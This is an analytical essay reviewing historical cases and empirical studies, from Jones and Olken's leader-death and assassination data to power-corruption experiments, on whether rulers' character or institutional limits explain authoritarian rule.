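In *Defending democracy*, Capoccia (2001) compared Italy and Germany with Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Finland, three democracies that survived strong extremist challenges between the wars. The far-right Lapua Movement had helped Pehr Evind Svinhufvud, a conservative, become Finland's president in 1931. When some of its supporters took up arms the next year, he told them by radio to go home. The authorities then banned the movement under a law it had demanded for use against communists. Germany's president,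 Paul von Hindenburg, was also an elderly conservative whose friends urged him to accommodate the far right, and he made Hitler chancellor.

Hindenburg was more constrained than the Finnish president. The Nazis were the largest party in the German parliament, and together with the Communists they held a majority of the seats, so no chancellor could win a majority without one or the other. The Lapua Movement had no comparable bloc. But Hindenburg still had a choice. He had refused to appoint Hitler in August 1932, and the Nazis had since lost about two million votes.

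Harvard Magazine's *Will Global Democracy Survive?* (2022) reports that Ziblatt accepts that discontent helps extremist parties grow, but also stresses how mainstream politicians respond. His co-author Levitsky, however, wrote of the former Soviet countries in *Structure vs. Choice* (2014) that policy choices generally affect democratisation only within certain structural limits. He thinks leadership matters much less where a country's ties to the West are either very strong or very weak.

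The opposition's choices can matter too. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* compares Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela, and finds that when an elected leader was weakening democracy, irregular attempts to remove that leader made democratic collapse more likely. The opposition was especially likely to make such attempts after losing elections, so its electoral position partly explains its choice.

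### Measuring commitment to democracy

Case studies can't show how often politicians' beliefs decide the outcome. In *Democratic Breakdown and Survival* (2013), Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán tried to measure this in Latin America's twenty countries from 1945 to 2005. Nineteen research assistants wrote reports on more than 290 presidential administrations and usually identified three to seven powerful actors in each. They assessed 1,460 actors in all, including presidents, parties, unions, armies and guerrilla groups.

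Because many politicians claim to support democracy, the researchers looked mainly for evidence against that claim. They used ten signs, such as claiming to be the people's only representative, calling peaceful opponents enemies of the country, or questioning democratic procedures after an unfavourable result. An actor scored 1 for showing none of these signs, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour and 0 for hostility to democracy or inconsistent support for it. A country's score was the average of its actors' scores. The researchers scored radicalism separately, mainly by whether actors wanted policies far to the left or right and refused to compromise on them or wait for them.

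Both scores predicted whether democratic and semi-democratic governments survived. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán estimated that if every actor after 1978 had been radical and none had been committed to democracy, the average system would have had a 17% risk of breaking down each year and lasted about six years. If all had been moderate and committed to democracy, the annual risk would have been 0.04%. At that rate, an average democracy would last 2,500 years, so the estimate should not be taken literally. The actual breakdown rate fell from 9.3% a year in 1945–77 to 0.8% in 1978–2005.

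Economic conditions had no clear direct effect. Argentina's democracy broke down in 1976, when income per person was $6,857, while Costa Rica's began in 1949 with an income of $1,836 and lasted for generations.

One objection is that the scores draw on the behaviour they are supposed to explain. A government that frequently manipulates institutional rules for its own advantage counts as uncommitted to democracy, but such manipulation is also one of the ways democracies end. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán reply that they classified political systems by separate rules, and that in many cases actors took their positions well before the breakdown. They also admit that a crisis could make actors more radical or less committed. Their reply is only partly convincing, because an early attack on the rules may be the first stage of the breakdown. Scores based only on what leaders said and did before they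 held power would be a better test of intentions.

López, who reviewed their later book in 2015, adds that the design gives limited evidence about causes. He also suspects that organisations seem so important partly because historians rely on the documents that organisations produce.

That book, Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán's *Democracies and Dictatorships in Latin America*, makes a narrower claim than the view that a leader's character decides the outcome. It places its theory between structural explanations and explanations based on individual leaders, and gives organisations a large role. In a country with five powerful actors, a president who went from complete hostility to complete commitment would raise the average score by only 0.2.

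The timing also suggests that circumstances shaped these commitments. Seventeen of the twenty countries were dictatorships in 1977, but only two were by 1991. It is unlikely that so many politicians developed better characters at once. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán found that democracies were safer when more of the region was democratic. In Argentina, parties and unions had often supported coups before 1976, but after 1983 they defended democracy through hyperinflation and a rise in urban poverty from 16% in 1994 to 45% in 2002. Their commitment seems to have made a real difference, but Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán attribute it to the brutality of the military government that took power in 1976.

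### What dictators want

Selectorate theory and many other models assume that dictators want above all to stay in office. One political scientist examined this assumption by reading 695 obituaries of 297 dictators who held power at some point between 1945 and 2008. Most of the obituaries came from major British and American newspapers, and the writers were typically foreign correspondents or scholars who knew the country well.

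For 43% of the dictators, an obituary directly mentioned ideological aims or concern for the people. For 16%, one described the dictator as driven by power, wealth or opportunism. The researcher also rated each dictator's overall motives on a four-point scale. Of the 281 who could be rated, 25% were rated as strongly driven by policy and another 44% as leaning that way. About 29% lived modestly, while 13% clearly enriched themselves. About 7% left office entirely voluntarily and 22% partly so, for example by accepting an election defeat that they could probably have resisted by force.

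Obituary writers, like voters, have to infer motives from words and conduct. The researcher compared 15 randomly chosen cases with biographies and histories and found no tendency to exaggerate ideology. Even if the judgments are right, an ideological ruler is not necessarily benign, as shown by Pol Pot, the leader of Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, who had strong convictions.

These results are good evidence that rulers have different aims, and that greedy people are not the only ones who win the struggle for power. They can't show that good aims prevent authoritarian power, because every ruler in the sample had it. Dictators who cared more about policy were also no less authoritarian than the rest.

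The voluntary departures support the view that character decides more strongly, since many other dictators with similar power stayed until they died or were removed. But leaving office does not always mean giving up control. Julius Nyerere stepped down as president of Tanzania in 1985 and led its only legal party for another five years. Lee Kuan Yew gave up Singapore's premiership in 1990 but remained in the cabinet until 2011.

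### Washington in 1783 and 1796

In March 1783 the American war against Britain was nearly over, and Congress had not paid its army. An anonymous address to the officers at Newburgh, New York, urged them to refuse to disband until they were paid. George Washington, their commander, met them and condemned the proposal. While reading them a letter, he put on spectacles and apologised, saying he had grown grey in their service and was now going blind. The officers declared their loyalty to Congress, and Washington resigned his command in December.

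A defender of the structural view could reply that Washington had little to seize. Congress could not tax, the thirteen states had their own legislatures and militias, and about three million people were scattered over a vast area. By December most of the soldiers had gone home. Napoleon made a similar argument in exile. According to Emmanuel de Las Cases, who recorded his conversations, Napoleon said he would gladly have been a Washington in America, but that Washington could not have behaved that way in France.

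The reply is stronger for December than for March, when the army was still together and some officers were ready to defy Congress. An aide to Horatio Gates, the senior general under Washington at the camp, wrote the address, and some historians suspect that Gates supported it. If he did, two generals in similar positions chose differently. Yet the officers mainly wanted their pay, and an attempt to coerce Congress might have broken up the union without making anyone a dictator. The episode is better evidence of Washington's intentions than of his having prevented authoritarian rule.

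Washington had more to give up in 1796, when he declined to seek a third term as president. The Constitution then set no limit on terms, electors had twice chosen him unanimously, and he would probably have won again. However, he was 64, tired and hurt by newspaper attacks. A third term would not have given him authoritarian power either, because Congress would still have controlled spending and he would have had to win another election to serve a fourth.

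Washington's decision not to seek a third term probably mattered most for his successors. He died in December 1799, before a third term would have ended. If he had won one, he would have held the office until his death, and later presidents might have expected to do the same. Instead, no president served more than two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. Washington's decision became part of the structure that later presidents faced, which is one way a leader's character can affect politics after his death.

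### Mandela in 1999

Nelson Mandela is close to an ideal test case for good intentions, because he suffered for accountable government before he had power. He spent 27 years in prison and refused a conditional offer of release in 1985. He became South Africa's president in 1994 and left in 1999 after one term, although the constitution allowed two. His party, the African National Congress, won an even larger majority that year under Thabo Mbeki.

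Mandela would have found it hard to make himself irremovable. Parliament elects South Africa's president and can dismiss him, and his party later forced both Mbeki and Jacob Zuma to resign. The country also had an independent Constitutional Court and a free press. Mandela was therefore a benign leader under fairly strong limits, and every view predicts the same result in such a case.

Mandela also respected those limits. When the court struck down two of his proclamations in 1995, he publicly accepted its decision. He gave up little by doing so, because his party had the votes to pass the necessary law through parliament.

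Mandela's age is another explanation for his departure, since he was 80, but age alone does not make rulers retire. Robert Mugabe stayed in power in Zimbabwe until the army forced him out at 93. Mbeki, who was much younger than Mandela, is a closer comparison because he held the same office under the same constitution. In 2007 he sought a third term as party leader, which would have given him great influence over the choice of the next president, but the party's delegates voted him down. The two men seem to have wanted different things from the same office, but South Africa's government remained accountable under both because Mbeki's party was able to refuse him.

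### Hitler's aims and the system around him

Hitler announced many of his intentions before he took power. In *Mein Kampf* (1925–26), he rejected majority rule, attacked the Jews and called for Germany to conquer land in the east. At a trial in Leipzig in 1930, he testified that his party would come to power legally and then reshape the state as it saw fit. Within about eighteen months of becoming chancellor in 1933, he banned all other parties, had rivals murdered and took over the president's powers.

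Every view predicts authoritarian rule when a ruler who seeks it faces weak limits on his power. His case still offers evidence about whether another leader in his place would have acted as he did, and historians have long disagreed about how much his aims explain.

"Intentionalists" such as Klaus Hildebrand and Lucy Dawidowicz believed that Hitler's war and the genocide of the Jews carried out aims he had held since the 1920s. "Functionalists" such as Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen put more weight on how his government worked. Mommsen called Hitler "in some respects a weak dictator", who put off decisions and worried mainly about his own prestige.

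Mommsen described a process of cumulative radicalisation. The cabinet stopped meeting in 1938, and ministries, party offices and the SS had overlapping powers. They competed for Hitler's favour by proposing harsher measures, and no court or parliament could protect anyone who urged restraint. Each measure also created problems that officials used to justify a worse one. They deported Jews to crowded ghettos in occupied Poland, for example, and when hunger and disease followed, some proposed murder as the solution. Mommsen thought this process could lead to genocide without a long-held plan or a single order from Hitler.

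In a 1993 essay, Ian Kershaw offered a way to combine the structural explanation with the one based on Hitler's intentions. He took its central idea from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a Prussian official, who said that Hitler could not order everything himself and that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer". Officials guessed what Hitler would want and acted before he asked, and those who guessed well gained power. Many initiatives therefore came from officials rather than from Hitler, but his known aims guided them.

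Hitler was evidently strong enough to change the course of a policy when he wanted to, as the murder of disabled people shows. The killing of children began after a father petitioned Hitler to let doctors end his disabled baby's life. Officials in Hitler's private chancellery turned the case into a programme, and he later signed an authorisation that they used to kill adults as well. In August 1941, after public protests, he ordered them to stop gassing adult patients in Germany. They did, although doctors went on killing patients by other means.

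The same system let Hitler's subordinates govern differently from one another. He told Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, who governed neighbouring parts of annexed Poland, to make their territories German and said that he would not ask about their methods. Both were responsible for mass murder. But Forster reclassified large numbers of Poles as Germans with few checks, while Greiser insisted on strict racial tests and persecuted most Poles as outsiders. Because Hitler had given them similar instructions, their own beliefs and rivalries probably explain much of the difference.

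Kershaw's explanation could apply to rulers with much better aims. Officials whose careers depend on pleasing one person have reason to anticipate his wishes even if he is kind, and they may go further than he wants. In Hitler's case, the worst proposals were usually in line with what he had been saying for years.

A different chancellor might still have ruled as an autocrat. Franz von Papen and Kurt von Schleicher, the last two chancellors before Hitler, governed by presidential decree and considered postponing elections beyond the constitutional limit. Henry Ashby Turner argued in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) that the main alternative to Hitler was a military government, which would have been authoritarian but would not have started a world war or carried out the Holocaust. Nobody can test this directly, but if Turner was right, weak institutions made some form of authoritarian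 rule likely in Germany in 1933, and Hitler's aims explain why it led to genocide.

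## What happens when the leader changes or the institutions change

Researchers cannot rerun history with a different leader, so they have used deaths unrelated to politics, such as those from heart attacks or plane crashes, to measure how much difference a leader makes. Comparisons of the same leader under two sets of institutions are much rarer and rely mostly on the case of Leopold II.

### Leaders who died in office

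Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 to find out whether leaders affect economic growth. Comparing growth under different leaders can't show this, because growth also affects who leads. For example, voters tend to re-elect governments in good times, and fast growth makes coups less likely. Jones and Olken therefore studied leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the economy should not affect when such deaths happen. They left out assassinations, which may result from a political crisis.

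Growth data existed for the years around 57 of these deaths, including those of Mao, who had ruled China for nearly 27 years, and Harold Holt, an Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving in 1967. For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether growth changed more around these deaths than it normally did in the same countries. They counted changes in either direction, because growth should slow after a good leader dies and speed up after a bad one does.

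Suppose that growth varies from year to year by σ for reasons unrelated to leaders, that leaders' contributions to growth vary by θ, and that successive leaders resemble each other with a correlation of ρ. Let J be the variance of the changes in growth around deaths, divided by the variance that chance alone would produce. With T years on each side of a death:

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

If leaders make no difference, θ is 0 and J is 1. Jones and Olken found that J was 1.312. With T at 5, σ at 6 percentage points and no resemblance between successive leaders, θ is about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation above the average, which means better than about five in six others, would add about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16% richer than it would be under an average leader. If successive leaders do resemble each other, the true effect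 must be larger, at about 2.1 points with a correlation of 0.5.

The effect seemed to come from autocracies, which Jones and Olken defined as countries scoring zero or below on a standard democracy scale from −10 to 10. The last two columns of the table show how often results at least this strong would appear if leaders made no difference, under two statistical tests.

| | Deaths | Effect of a leader one standard deviation better | First test | Second test |
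|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All leaders** | 57 | 1.5 points a year | 6% | 2% |
| **Autocrats** | 29 | 2.1 points a year | 2% | 4% |
| **Democratic leaders** | 22 | None | 46% | 11% |

Mozambique is one of the most dramatic cases. Samora Machel ruled it as a one-party communist state from 1975 until he died in a plane crash in 1986. Income per person shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under him and grew by 2.4% a year afterwards. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, introduced market policies and multi-party elections, and made peace with the rebels. But the Cold War was also ending, and Machel himself had taken the country into the International Monetary Fund in 1984. No one can separate a leader's influence from such changes in a single case, so the statistical pattern matters more than the examples.

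Jones and Olken found a strong effect in the nine cases where an autocrat's country had no political parties, and none in the fifteen where it had them. Autocrats without a legislature also made more difference than those with one. These groups are very small, but the results suggest that even weak institutions can reduce how much depends on one person. Autocrats in the poorest countries had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken suggest that some of these states may have been too weak to carry out their leaders' wishes, so a ruler may need an effective government as well as freedom from checks for his character to have much influence on the economy.

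### Separating leadership from luck

One objection is that a sudden death disrupts a government whoever replaces the leader. The disruption alone could make growth change more than usual, which would look like evidence that leaders matter. Jones and Olken tried to rule this out by starting the later five-year period up to two years after the year of the death. The evidence for leaders as a whole then became weaker, and the effect was no longer significant in the second test. The evidence for autocrats weakened less. Growth also rose slightly on average after autocrats died, which is hard to explain by disruption.

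Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test of whether leaders affect growth that uses every leader, including those who lost elections or fell in coups. They first measure how much of the variation in growth seems to depend on who was in office. Then they shuffle the order of each country's leaders many times, without changing how long each one served, and repeat the measurement each time. If leaders affect growth, the true order should fit the data better than most shuffled ones.

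Suppose a country's economy grew by 5%, 5% and 1% in three successive years, and leader A governed for the first two years and leader B for the third. The leaders' identities then account for all the variation in growth. If B had governed in the first year and A in the other two, they would account for only a quarter of it. With only two leaders, the perfect match in the first case could easily be a coincidence, so the test needs many leaders who served for different lengths of time.

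The shuffling matters because ordinary statistics can make leaders look influential when they are not. When Berry and Fowler assigned random terms of office to the mayors of American cities, the mayors still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in employment. Some cities always do better than others, and good or bad times often last for several years, so employment can differ from one mayor's term to another's even if the mayors have no effect on it.

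Berry and Fowler found strong evidence that national leaders affect their economies, more so in autocracies than in democracies. American governors influenced public finances and crime but not general prosperity, and mayors had no detectable influence on any of these. The disruption of changing leaders is unlikely to explain the result for national leaders, because under Berry and Fowler's method it makes real differences between leaders harder to detect. Under Jones and Olken's method, it can create false differences. The two methods are biased in opposite directions, but both give evidence that autocrats affect their economies.

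Berry and Fowler's test has a different weakness. If bad growth causes leaders to lose office, changes of leader will coincide with changes in growth even if leaders have no effect on it. Their simulations suggested that this problem was small in their data. Jones and Olken's study largely avoids it by looking at leaders who died in office from causes such as illness, which bad growth is unlikely to bring about.

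In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) dispute that leaders affect growth more in autocracies than in democracies. They estimated each leader's contribution to growth separately and found that few leaders had a statistically significant effect, and that autocrats were no more likely to have one than democratic leaders. This could partly be because growth is more erratic in autocracies, so an autocrat's contribution has to be larger to be distinguishable from chance. But according to Berry and Fowler, Easterly and Pennings also found that leaders' effects varied at least as much in democracies. Berry and Fowler think such methods mistake trends for the work of leaders, as in the example of the mayors. Given their criticism, leaders probably do have a larger effect in autocracies, but it is more certain that they matter at all.

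Easterly and Pennings also found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a largely useless measure of what he contributed. A ruler who cites rising incomes as proof that he deserves more power may have had nothing to do with them.

Even if the difference between autocracies and democracies is real, limits on power may not fully explain it. Elections may make democratic leaders resemble each other by rejecting the worst candidates and those far from public opinion. Individual leaders would then seem to matter little, even if any one of them could do great damage. The finding about political parties in autocracies has the same problem. A ruling party may restrain its leader, but it may also choose a successor with similar views.

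### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

Growth does not directly measure whether a country can remove its rulers. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), a later study by the same two economists, looked at democracy. They searched newspaper archives for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main results use the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired the gun, set off the bomb or otherwise used the weapon.

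Assassins often strike during wars and other crises, so countries where someone tries to kill the leader are not typical. But once an attack has begun, small accidents often decide whether it succeeds. In November 1939 bad weather stopped Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. If he had stayed 13 minutes longer, a bomb would probably have killed him. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders. Jones and Olken therefore compared countries whose leaders died in such attacks with countries whose leaders survived them.

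The groups were similar beforehand in level of democracy, involvement in war, and the leader's age and time in office, though they differed in population. Attacks with guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and attacks with explosives only 7%, so the analysis also accounted for the type of weapon.

A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after assassins killed an autocrat than after they tried and failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow regular procedures. There was evidence that these effects lasted at least ten years. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on a country's institutions.

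This is strong evidence against the claim that structure alone determines whether authoritarian rule continues. The countries had similar institutions when the attacks happened, but their prospects changed depending on whether the leader was killed. Most of the difference seems to come from the successful attacks. Failed ones may slightly reduce the chance of democracy, perhaps because survivors crack down, though Jones and Olken consider this part of their analysis more speculative. Since about three-quarters of attacks fail, the two effects roughly cancel out, and an attempt to assassinate an autocrat does little on average to make democracy more likely. Successful assassinations also seem to make small armed conflicts worse.

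But the result doesn't show that the dead rulers had worse intentions than their successors. An autocrat's death changes part of the structure as well as the person, because it also removes the network of loyalty and fear that he built. As Melnick and colleagues' model of a ruler's early years suggests, a new leader doesn't yet know whom to trust and has to offer more to more people. He might hold elections because he is weak, even if he wants what the dead ruler wanted.

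Deaths from other causes also rarely end authoritarian rule. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. A ruling group has time to agree on an heir as its leader ages, which may be one reason assassinations have more effect. Replacing an autocrat can thus change how a country's economy performs without making its people any more able to remove their rulers.

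### One king and two governments

Leopold II ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so comparing his two governments keeps the leader the same while the institutions differ. In *Dateline Congo*, Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast between them by how many people Leopold had to keep happy. In Belgium, he needed ministers who could command a majority in parliament. In the Congo, he needed only the Force Publique, the armed men who collected his rubber. They received low wages and large commissions, so they earned more by extracting more rubber, and no law limited what they could do to get it. Officers also rewarded soldiers for killing supposed rebels and counted severed hands as proof, which led soldiers to mutilate people who had not rebelled.

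The Belgian half of the comparison fits the theory less well than it first appears to. At the start of Leopold's reign, only 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people, or about 2%, could vote. The 1889 law limiting child labour mainly helped families without a vote. However, riots and strikes had spread through Belgium's industrial towns in 1886, and troops had killed some of the strikers. Workers could therefore frighten the government before they could vote it out, so the number of voters understates the pressure on the king.

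It is also unclear how much of Belgium's policy was Leopold's own. He had real power and twice got rid of a cabinet whose policies he disliked. But parliament passed the laws, and he openly regretted how much the constitution limited him. The comparison may partly be between a parliament's actions and a king's.

The two countries differed in other ways that could explain Leopold's conduct. He may have treated the Congolese worse because he was a racist, because he never visited the Congo and did not have to see what his agents did, or because forced labour was the quickest way to profit from wild rubber. Bueno de Mesquita replies to the racism explanation that Mobutu ruled in much the same way. Mobutu lived in the country, so his rule also counts against the explanation that Leopold was too far away to see the abuse. But on Bueno de Mesquita's figures, Leopold was responsible for millions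 of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands. Both men had few limits on their power, so something else has to explain that difference.

Belgium's parliament took control of the Congo from Leopold in 1908, after a campaign abroad exposed the atrocities there. The new rulers were just as far away and no less likely to be racist, but Bueno de Mesquita judges their government a significant improvement, though still bad. Parliamentary control can't explain all of the improvement, because the price of wild rubber fell sharply after 1910 as plantations in Asia expanded, which made forced collection less profitable.

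The French Congo, across the river, is harder for Bueno de Mesquita to explain. France was a republic in which all adult men could vote. Yet in 1899 it divided much of the colony among private companies, and they too took hostages and forced people to collect rubber. He argues that parliaments at home restrained other colonial powers at least modestly, but that restraint was weak in the French companies' territory.

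| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leopold in Belgium and in the Congo** | Ruler and period | Limits, race of the ruled, distance, source of profit | Far worse in the Congo |
| **The Congo under Leopold and under Mobutu** | Country and weak limits | Ruler, his race, distance, period | Plunder under both, many more deaths under Leopold |
| **The Congo before and after 1908** | Country, race, distance | Who governed and, soon afterwards, the price of rubber | Less brutal after 1908 |
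| **Leopold's Congo and the French Congo** | Region, race, distance, source of profit | Whether the ruler had to answer to voters at home | Forced labour and hostage-taking in both |

In all the worst cases, the people who suffered had no way to remove or restrain their rulers. Limits imposed by other people, such as French voters, protected them much less. This supports the idea that rulers must be accountable to the people they govern. Racism also helps explain why Europeans who demanded parliaments for themselves gave the Congolese none. Leopold wanted forced labour because it was profitable, and the lack of limits on his power let him impose it for so long.

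Few other people have ruled two countries, but Bueno de Mesquita mentions Chiang Kai-shek, who led China for about 20 years and Taiwan for 25. Chiang's government on the mainland was notoriously corrupt and lost a civil war, whereas in Taiwan it carried out a successful land reform and the economy grew quickly. His supporters had changed, since his party had depended on landlords in China but owed nothing to those in Taiwan. Losing the mainland had also taught him the consequences of failure. Neither government gave its people a way to remove him, so the comparison only shows how an unaccountable ruler governs, not whether he stays unaccountable.

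### Coalition sizes set by experimenters

Leopold designed one of the two governments himself, a flaw in his case that no historical comparison can correct. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory, where they set the rules. In an experiment published in *Political Science Research and Methods*, researchers assigned leaders to groups that differed in how many supporters a leader needed, to test selectorate theory's prediction that leaders who need more supporters spend more on public goods.

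If people are randomly assigned to lead the groups, the mix of generous and selfish leaders should be the same under both sets of rules. A difference in how leaders share out the money would then have to come from the rules. Neither the Leopold case nor the regressions on country data can establish that the rules cause such a difference. The participants would also all have the same culture, income and technology.

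But such an experiment tests only how the need for supporters affects spending. A student playing a leader has no army, no record of past crimes and no reason to fear prison when the session ends. He also usually can't change the rules to prevent his own removal, the step that turns a badly behaved leader into an authoritarian one. Other experiments study a different question, whether having power changes how people behave.

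### Why growth is a poor measure of authoritarian rule

Most of these studies measure how rulers use their power, not whether anyone can take it away from them. Jones and Olken name Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping as leaders whose successful policies a democracy might have blocked, and Robert Mugabe and Samora Machel as leaders whose disastrous policies it might have prevented. The two pairs are at opposite extremes in a study of growth but belong close together in a study of authoritarian power, because all four leaders governed for years without effective checks.

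The same is true of government spending. A ruler who builds schools may be buying support for permanent rule, and an accountable government may cut its budget because voters want lower taxes.

Governments also report their own growth figures. In a 2022 study, Luis Martínez compared official figures with satellite images of night-time lights and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about a third. If a new autocrat puts more pressure on statisticians than the last one did, reported growth will change even if actual growth does not. This could account for some of the difference that studies of leaders find between autocracies and democracies.

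Jones and Olken's assassination study avoids most of these problems because it measures democracy and the way power changes hands. It found that a leader's death affected institutions in autocracies but had no detectable effect on them in democracies. This is consistent with the studies of growth and with the results for autocracies without parties or legislatures. Together, the evidence suggests that who the ruler is matters more when he faces fewer limits.

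This pattern suggests that institutions determine how much a leader's character matters. Hume made a similar point when he remarked that a power may be safe in one king's hands and excessive in another's. The pattern conflicts with the view that circumstances dictate what an autocrat does, because replacing one autocrat with another would then change very little. It conflicts just as much with the view that character matters equally everywhere.

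Weak limits give a well-intentioned ruler more room to do good, as the theory of coalition size also implies, but they make everyone else's safety depend on his staying well-intentioned and on his successor being so too. In Jones and Olken's data, growth was on average no higher or lower after a leader's death than before it. Countries that relied on one person's qualities got a better leader about as often as a worse one.

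These studies do not show how often weak limits turn a well-meaning leader into an autocrat. The autocrats in them already had authoritarian power when they died, and the researchers did not measure what any of them had wanted when they took office. Jones and Olken did look for one sign that long rule makes leaders worse. If it did, growth should have improved most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest. Neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth changed, but a ruler can become more repressive, or less willing to leave, without affecting growth.

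## Whether power changes people or selects the wrong ones

A ruler who governs badly may have become worse in office, or power may have let him act on aims he already had. He may also have won power because he was more ruthless than his rivals. If power changes people, the public needs to limit how long anyone can hold it. If power only reveals the aims people already had, voters should ask how a candidate behaved when nobody could stop him. If ruthless people are more likely to win power, a country has to change how it chooses its leaders.

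### Acton's dictum

Lord Acton is the best-known source for the view that power changes people. "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," he wrote in April 1887 in a letter to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman who had written a history of the papacy. The letter is printed in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton thought Creighton had been far too kind to the medieval popes who created the Inquisition. As Acton understood him, Creighton wanted historians to judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton replied that any presumption should be against the powerful, and stronger the more power they held, because historians had to make up for the lack of courts that could punish them.

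Acton was therefore giving historians a rule for judging people, and he had not systematically studied what power does to them. In the next sentence he added that great men are almost always bad, even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes them worse. This suggests he thought many of them were bad before they took office.

Acton also advised historians to base their final judgment of a person on his worst action. A king makes many decisions that can ruin or kill people, while a shopkeeper makes few. By this standard the king would usually look worse, even if the two men had the same character and power had changed neither.

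### Experiments that hand out power

Experimenters can rule out selection by assigning power at random. The psychologist David Kipnis ran an early study of this kind in 1972, in which 28 business students supervised workers they could not see. Half could change workers' pay or transfer them, and the other half could only persuade them. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the students with these powers relied on persuasion in only 32 of 198 attempts to influence a worker. They also rated their workers lower than the other students did, and only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of the students without powers.

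These results are weaker than they look. The students without powers could only use persuasion. The difference over coffee was 5 of 14 against 11 of 14, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Students with powers were also less likely to attribute workers' effort to the workers' own motivation, but a supervisor who has just offered someone a raise has good reason to think the money made a difference.

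MacLellan found no published replication by 2013, and none of the specialists he contacted knew of one. He ran a pilot with seven participants and concluded that modern students hardly used their powers. But he counted only threats, and all four participants with powers had offered raises, so the pilot is inconclusive.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues ran a larger experiment with real money, reported in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). They randomly divided 478 students at a Swiss business school into leaders and followers. Each of the 162 leaders could keep a default split of 220 points for the leader and 190 for each follower, choose a more equal split, or choose a selfish option that gave the leader 50 more points and took 60 from the followers in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave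 them 150 more points and took 180 from the followers.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later ran the same game with 149 leaders at another European university (*Does power corrupt the mind?*). The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish or very selfish option. The original figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the later ones are simple shares.

| | Original experiment | Later experiment |
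|---|---|---|
| **One follower, three options** | 39% | 24% |
| **Three followers, three options** | 61% | 26% |
| **One follower, four options** | 59% | 53% |
| **Three followers, four options** | 78% | 47% |

Having more followers made leaders more selfish in the original experiment but not in the later one. Having the extra option made them more selfish in both, but that effect was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had left out because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. The overall figures may have been lower in the later experiment because its leaders answered questions about moral dilemmas before they divided the money.

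It is also unclear whether power changed anyone in these games. A leader with three followers took only 20 points from each by choosing the selfish option, compared with 60 from a single follower, so he may have felt that he was doing less harm. The extra option was also more tempting. In Bendahan and colleagues' model, a leader gains l for each unit he takes and loses k in psychological discomfort for each unit beyond what others consider fair. He takes more than his fair share whenever k is less than l, and they assume that power lowers k. But suppose that breaking the norm at all causes a fixed amount of guilt, which he would give up 100 points to avoid. Then, without any change in his conscience, he will refuse to break the norm for 50 points and agree to break it for 150.

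Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment followed 168 leaders over 15 rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and about 3% endorsed the selfish option. Seventy-two randomly chosen leaders gained two more followers after the fifth round, and after the tenth they could also choose a very selfish option. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 81% of those who gained power made at least one selfish choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of those who did not.

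The timing again points to temptation. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at first, 25% after they received more followers and 39% after they received the very selfish option. The first increase could easily be due to chance. For the other leaders, the figure stayed at about 14%. Whatever the mechanism, people's statements about responsible leadership predicted their behavior poorly, even when they had little power.

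### Whether good character protects people

If power reveals character, it should affect good and bad people differently. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2014) defines power as the discretion and means to impose one's will on others, and notes that its effects are not always negative. People with more discretion face fewer outside constraints, so their own traits may have more influence on what they do. A review by the psychologist Melissa Williams, described in Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*, lists personality, individualism, values and the desire for power as traits that can lead a powerful person towards ethical or unethical conduct.

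Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They first measured people's moral identity, meaning how much they cared about having traits such as generosity. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they studied 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some participants wrote about a time they felt powerful, and others wrote about an ordinary day. The undergraduates could then each take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody would win.

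Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern. This evidence suggests that power makes some people behave better.

Bendahan and colleagues found that leaders who scored high on a test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but gaining power did not affect them detectably less than it affected other leaders. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. Mead (2018) proposed that power may make such people feel more entitled. In that case, power would change people, but their existing traits would influence how much.

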